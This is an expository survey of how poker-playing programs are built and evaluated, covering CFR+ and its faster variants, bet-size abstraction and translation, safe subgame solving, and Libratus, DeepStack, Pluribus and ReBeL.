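In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer judged that they were unlikely ever to solve full-scale poker. Bowling and colleagues quote this judgement and present Cepheus as the end of a long effort to solve such a game.

Koller and Pfeffer were right that they were nowhere close to solving full-scale poker. Limit hold'em has about 6 trillion times as many nodes as the largest poker games they had solved. They were also right about their own method, since a linear program for all of limit hold'em is still far too large to solve. Cepheus did not solve their example of full-scale poker, five-card draw, whose tree is more than ten million times as large as that of limit hold'em.

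Koller and Pfeffer were wrong to say "ever", at least for limit hold'em. They inferred from the size of the tree that no future method was likely to succeed. But a solver does not have to store the tree or its payoffs, and an approximate solution can be good enough that no human opponent would notice the difference. These two facts made it possible for CFR+ to produce such a solution for limit hold'em, which people play competitively, 18 years after the forecast. If "solve" means finding an exact optimal strategy, as Gala did for small games, the forecast still holds even for limit hold'em.

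### Faster solvers since Cepheus

Researchers have continued to modify CFR. Discounted CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), gives less weight to regrets from early iterations. Some versions discount positive and negative regrets by different amounts. Predictive CFR+, which Farina and colleagues presented in 2021, uses a forecast of the next payoffs to choose each strategy. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) still count CFR+, discounted CFR and the predictive versions among the best methods.

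Other work speeds up the iterations themselves. Graphics processors are good at applying one operation to many numbers at once, but walking a game tree takes millions of tiny steps that depend on one another. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as operations on matrices and vectors and ran it up to about 10,000 times faster than OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games and algorithms, ran on an ordinary processor. OpenSpiel is easy to beat, however, because its developers wrote it for readability. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that an earlier graphics-processor version was much slower than the best programs for a single ordinary processor core.

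Li and Huang (2026) overcame this obstacle in *GPU-CFR*. They noticed that the tree and the order of the calculations stay the same in every iteration, and only the numbers change. Their program therefore works out the sequence of operations once, groups the steps at the same depth of the tree, and has the graphics processor replay the sequence in every iteration. On eight test games, it ran 30 to 80 times as fast as Kim's program on the same hardware. On the four largest, it was 14 to 258 times as fast as LiteEFG, one of the fastest freely available programs for ordinary processors. For a hold'em endgame with 83,040 information sets, one iteration of CFR+ took 0.4 milliseconds.

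These speeds apply to games that fit in the memory of one graphics processor. Li and Huang's program needs about 570 bytes per node, so 80 gigabytes would hold about 140 million nodes, but limit hold'em has 8.5 × 10^17. Limit hold'em still appears to be the largest game that anyone has solved in full to a stated accuracy. Faster iterations help most with smaller trees that a program must solve many times, or within seconds during a hand.

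## No-limit hold'em: restricting bets and re-solving during play

Because players can choose their bet sizes, no-limit hold'em has more than 10^161 information sets, far too many even for CFR+. In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm still considered the game far beyond any method that solves a game directly. Programs therefore begin with *action abstraction*, in which the solver considers only a few bet sizes. Opponents can bet other amounts, and programs lost a lot of money to such bets until researchers found a sound way to re-solve parts of the game during play.

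### Choosing the bet sizes

Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008), in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold’em poker player*, explained how they chose the bets for Tartanian, their entry in the 2007 computer poker competition. Besides folding, checking and calling, they kept three options:

- A bet of half the pot. It works as a bluff if the opponent folds more than one time in three, and an opponent who wins one time in four can afford to call, so it also earns money for strong hands.
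- A bet the size of the pot. A caller must now win one time in three, which is too often for most drawing hands.
- Going all-in. This is usually a poor move, but beginners make it often, and including it prepares the program for very large bets.

They left out very small bets, which almost any hand can call. They also left out bets of more than half a player's stack, because a player who has put in that much will nearly always call with the rest. They allowed at most three bets per round.

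Later researchers automated part of this choice. Hawkin, Holte and Szafron wrote an algorithm that adjusts the range of each bet separately. For no-limit hold'em, it produced an abstraction about a third the size of a leading hand-made one. Choosing well is difficult because the best moves in the full game don't always make the best abstraction. In *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases in which a program improved when they added bad moves to its abstraction and removed optimal ones.

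### Interpreting other bets

When an opponent makes a bet that the abstraction leaves out, the program has to treat it as one of the bets the abstraction includes, a step called *action translation*. In the 2007 competition, Tartanian chose the nearest size in chips. At the start of a hand, its model allowed the first player to put in 5 chips (a pot-sized raise) or 999 (all-in). If the opponent put in 500, Tartanian treated it as 5, the nearer of the two, and would call with hands that were much too weak. Another entrant, PokeMinn, often put in 144 chips before the flop. It won an average of 42 chips (21 big blinds) per hand from Tartanian, even though it finished ninth out of ten and Tartanian finished second.

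Gilpin and colleagues proposed comparing ratios instead. A bet of 500 is 100 times 5 but about half of 999, so the program would treat it as all-in. This is more sensible, but any fixed rule treats a whole range of bets alike, and an opponent can choose the most profitable bet in that range.

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, built an opponent that did this without looking at its own cards. Suppose the blinds are $1 and $2, the stacks are $1,000, and both players just call before the flop. The pot is $4 and each player has $998 left. The ratio rule treats any flop bet up to √(4 × 998), or about $63, as a pot-sized bet of $4. If the opponent bets $63 and the program calls, the real pot is $130, but the pot in the program's model is $12. On the turn, the opponent makes the smallest bet that counts as all-in, about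 $349. The model treats this as a bet of $994 into a pot of $12, so the program folds far too often and loses the $65 it has put in.

This opponent won $27 a hand. Schnizlein and colleagues also developed a method for finding, within 100 hands, which bets a program treats alike.

To address this, they chose at random between the two neighbouring sizes, favouring the closer one. The opponent that ignored its cards then lost $5.66 a hand. A subtler opponent, which bet more with good hands and less with bad ones, still won $1.50 a hand, down from $5.42. In Leduc hold'em, this random translation reduced exploitability for all eight sets of bet sizes they tested.

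Ganzfried and Sandholm derived a better formula for the probabilities from simplified poker games. Measure every bet as a fraction of the pot, and let the opponent's bet x lie between the allowed sizes A and B. The program treats x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) ÷ [(B − A)(1 + x)],

and otherwise as B. To see why, consider an opponent who bluffs with a bet of x. The bluff wins the pot if the program folds and loses x if it calls, so bluffing breaks even when the program calls with probability 1/(1 + x). The formula makes the program call this often on average.

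For example, suppose the model contains bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bets three-quarters of it. Then

f(0.75) = (0.25 × 1.5) ÷ (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7.

The program should call a half-pot bet 2/3 of the time and a pot-sized bet 1/2 of the time. Its overall calling frequency is 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which equals 1/(1 + 0.75). The program described in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) used this formula against professionals.

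However, even if the program calls a bet with the right frequency, it can still have the wrong pot size later in the hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example with a pot of 5,000 and 17,500 left in each stack. The opponent bets 10,000, and the program treats it as 5,000 and calls. In the model, the pot is now 15,000 and each player has 12,500 left, but the real numbers are 25,000 and 7,500. If the opponent then goes all-in, the program will fold any hand that wins less than 31% of the time, when it should call with any hand that wins more than 19%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis, describes random translation as a superficial fix for a serious problem.

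### Why a part of the game cannot be solved alone

A program could avoid translating the bet by building a new tree that starts from the real bet and pot, and solving the rest of the hand. But the opponent's information sets can cross the edge of the new tree, an obstacle that Koller and Pfeffer raised in 1995.

A program can avoid splitting information sets by including every pair of hands that fits the shared cards and the betting so far. On the river there are 1,081 × 990, or about 1.07 million, such pairs. The part of the tree that starts from all of them is called a *subgame*. The best play inside the subgame still depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the tree.

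Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and either sells it or plays. Selling is worth $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side without seeing the coin. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

| Player 2's guess | Player 1's best plan | Player 1's average |
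|---|---|---|
| always heads | sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |
| always tails | play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| heads 1/4, tails 3/4 | selling and playing are equally good | $0 |

If the two selling prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time instead of one-quarter, although nothing inside the guessing subgame has changed. A program given only the subgame could not determine which of these strategies to use.

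### Holding the opponent to outside values

Programs deal with this by first computing a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the *blueprint*. In their example blueprint, player 1 plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays player 1 $1. The best reply to player 2's poor strategy earns player 1 an average of $0.50.

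*Unsafe* subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, the coin shows heads 60% of the time when player 1 plays, so player 2 always guesses heads. But player 1 can respond by playing only with tails, for an average of $0.75, which makes the new solution worse than the blueprint.

*Safe* subgame solving makes no such assumption. For each coin outcome (or poker hand), it gives the opponent an added choice between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff. In the simplest version, *Resolving*, this payoff is what the opponent's best play in the subgame would earn against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 can always hold the opponent to these amounts by repeating the blueprint, so the solution cannot be more exploitable than the blueprint.

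The limits leave room for improvement, and the methods differ in how they use it:

| Method | Limits (heads; tails) | Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | none | always | $0.75 |
| Resolving, without forfeits | $0; $0.50 | from 1/2 to 3/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | $0; $0.50 | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | $0.50; $0.50 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Accurate estimates | $0.50; −$0.50 | 1/4 | $0 |

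*Maxmargin* pushes the opponent as far below both limits as possible. *Reach* solving also considers how the opponent reached the subgame. With heads, player 1 could have sold the coin for $0.50 instead of playing for $0, so playing was a mistake that cost $0.50. Player 2 can therefore raise the heads limit by that amount and concentrate on tails. In poker, this lets a program guard less against hands that the opponent should have folded earlier. If one early mistake can lead to several subgames, the program must not count the mistake's full value in each, because the combined increases in the limits could make the mistake profitable.

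The last row replaces the limits with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well. This gives up the strict guarantee, but if no estimate is off by more than Δ, Maxmargin's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing play only within the subgames. This works because an abstraction's value estimates can be much better than its strategy. In a two-round version of hold'em, an abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size gave a game value of 35 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, close to the true value of 37, although its strategy for one seat could lose 112 mbb per hand.

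Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in several such games, in mbb per hand. The last column combines estimates, Reach solving and an allowance for errors in the estimates:

| Game | Blueprint alone | Unsafe | Resolving | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, 2,000 buckets | 165 | 38 | 102 | 37 |
| Two rounds, 30,000 buckets | 41 | 397 | 23 | 9 |
| Three rounds, 20,000 buckets | 346 | 79 | 252 | 71 |

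Unsafe solving usually did well, which fits earlier results. When Ganzfried and Sandholm added it to their program for play on the river, the program gained 87 and 29 mbb per hand against the two strongest entrants of 2013, counting only hands that reached the river. But in the middle row, unsafe solving made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

The same technique can replace translation. Brown and Sandholm let one player bet half the pot or the whole pot, and let the other also bet three-quarters of the pot. With the translation formula, the first player's strategy was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand, nearly twice the loss from folding every hand. When the program instead solved a new subgame after each three-quarter bet, exploitability fell to 119 mbb per hand. They call this *nested* subgame solving, because the program can repeat it each time the opponent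 makes another unexpected bet.

### Libratus

Libratus, a program that combined these methods, beat four top professionals in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its three parts.

The blueprint covers the whole game. It distinguishes every hand before the flop and on it, but sorts the 55 million different turn hands into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion river hands into 1.25 million. Most of its bet sizes came from earlier strong programs. Libratus computed the blueprint with a sampling version of CFR that usually skips moves with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast. Skipping also reduced a problem with imperfect recall, where hands in the same bucket must share a strategy even though they call for different ones, because hands that a good player would have folded earlier no longer affect the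 shared strategy.

Once a hand reached the turn, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and used it only to estimate values. It solved the rest of the hand using CFR+ without buckets, then solved again after every further bet by the opponent. It used the unsafe method for the first solve, because this needed less stored information, and the safe method after that. According to Farina and Sandholm, Libratus could open the betting on the river with bets from a quarter of the pot to eight times the pot, or go all-in. It also changed all its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so that opponents had to keep adapting.

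The third part repaired gaps in the blueprint. Libratus still translated bets in the first two rounds, and the professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the program selected three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning. The repairs were meant to work against anyone who used the same bets, and the program did not model the players' mistakes.

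Before the match, Brown and Sandholm played versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Libratus | Winnings, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with small probabilities removed | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Nested solving as in the match | +63 ± 28 |

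The blueprint was therefore no better than the best earlier program, and the advantage came from solving again during play.

The professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialised in the two-player game. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days. To encourage serious play, the organisers guaranteed each $20,000 and divided another $120,000 among them according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

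Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, about three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent, and beat each player individually. It won about 17,600 big blinds in total. If the hands were independent, the probability of a result this large between equal players would be about 0.0002. The hands were not fully independent because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is too large for this to matter much. The match did not measure how exploitable Libratus was, and the full game is too large for anyone to compute it.

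### DeepStack and Pluribus

Researchers led from the University of Alberta developed DeepStack at the same time. It also solved subgames during play, but from the first round. It searched a limited distance ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where the search stopped. It could therefore respond to the exact size of an early bet, which Libratus usually had to translate. Clustering hands into 1,000 buckets shortened the network's input, which contained a probability for each bucket instead of each hand.

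In late 2016, DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 mbb per hand over about 45,000 hands. This margin is larger than Libratus's, but Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and that DeepStack's developers never showed that it could beat the best earlier programs.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. An equilibrium gives no guarantee against five opponents, so Pluribus relied on strategies that worked well in practice. Its search also stopped early, but at that point each player could choose among several ways of continuing, such as folding or raising more often, so the program depended less on a single prediction of its opponents' play. Pluribus used buckets in its blueprint and for later rounds in its search, but distinguished every hand in the current round. It won an average of 48 mbb per hand over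 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even with it.

### Learning without hand-made groups

Later programs removed the buckets. ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2020, gives its neural network a separate probability for each of the 1,326 hands a player may hold. The network learns through self-play how much a position is worth given these probabilities, and ReBeL uses these values to search ahead.

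ReBeL relies on a short list of bet sizes. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose new sizes for each position. In one position, it chose a bet of one big blind, which won 42 mbb more per hand than the default sizes. Overall, it beat its developers' copy of ReBeL by 64 mbb per hand, so the choice of bet sizes still matters when a network evaluates the hands.

Language models offer another approach. SpinGPT's developers found in 2025 that leading models played poker badly when just asked to, and suggest that the models' training data contained few good hands. The model they trained for poker beat Slumbot, a strong program based on abstraction, by 134 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 129. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang use a language model to design the groups instead of playing. To check that it was not just recalling poker advice, they also tested it on ROVER Trials,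 a betting game they invented, and gave it only the rules.

Learning is also useful beyond poker, as in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. A subgame solver for hold'em can consider every hand the opponent may hold, but no program can list every arrangement in Stratego. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned the game entirely by playing itself and did not search during play. It won 84% of its games against expert players on an online platform. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues added search to self-play and produced a program that plays far better than the best humans, at a training cost of a few thousand dollars. For poker-like games with too many hidden possibilities, *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a related method that considers only some of the positions that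 fit the public information.

In their 2025 paper on KrwEmd, Fu and colleagues wrote that poker programs based on deep learning had still not surpassed Libratus. Brown and Sandholm withheld Libratus's code, partly because people play the game for money, so a direct match cannot settle this. But Libratus and ReBeL both played Baby Tartanian8. Libratus won 63 mbb per hand and ReBeL won 9, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

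Against Dong Kim, however, ReBeL did better than Libratus, winning by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, while Libratus beat him by about 29 mbb per hand over a quarter of its match. The margins of error are so wide that this difference could easily be chance. Fu and colleagues are therefore right that no learned program has been shown to surpass Libratus, but the evidence that ReBeL is weaker comes from a single opponent, and newer programs such as RL-CFR may have caught up with Libratus.
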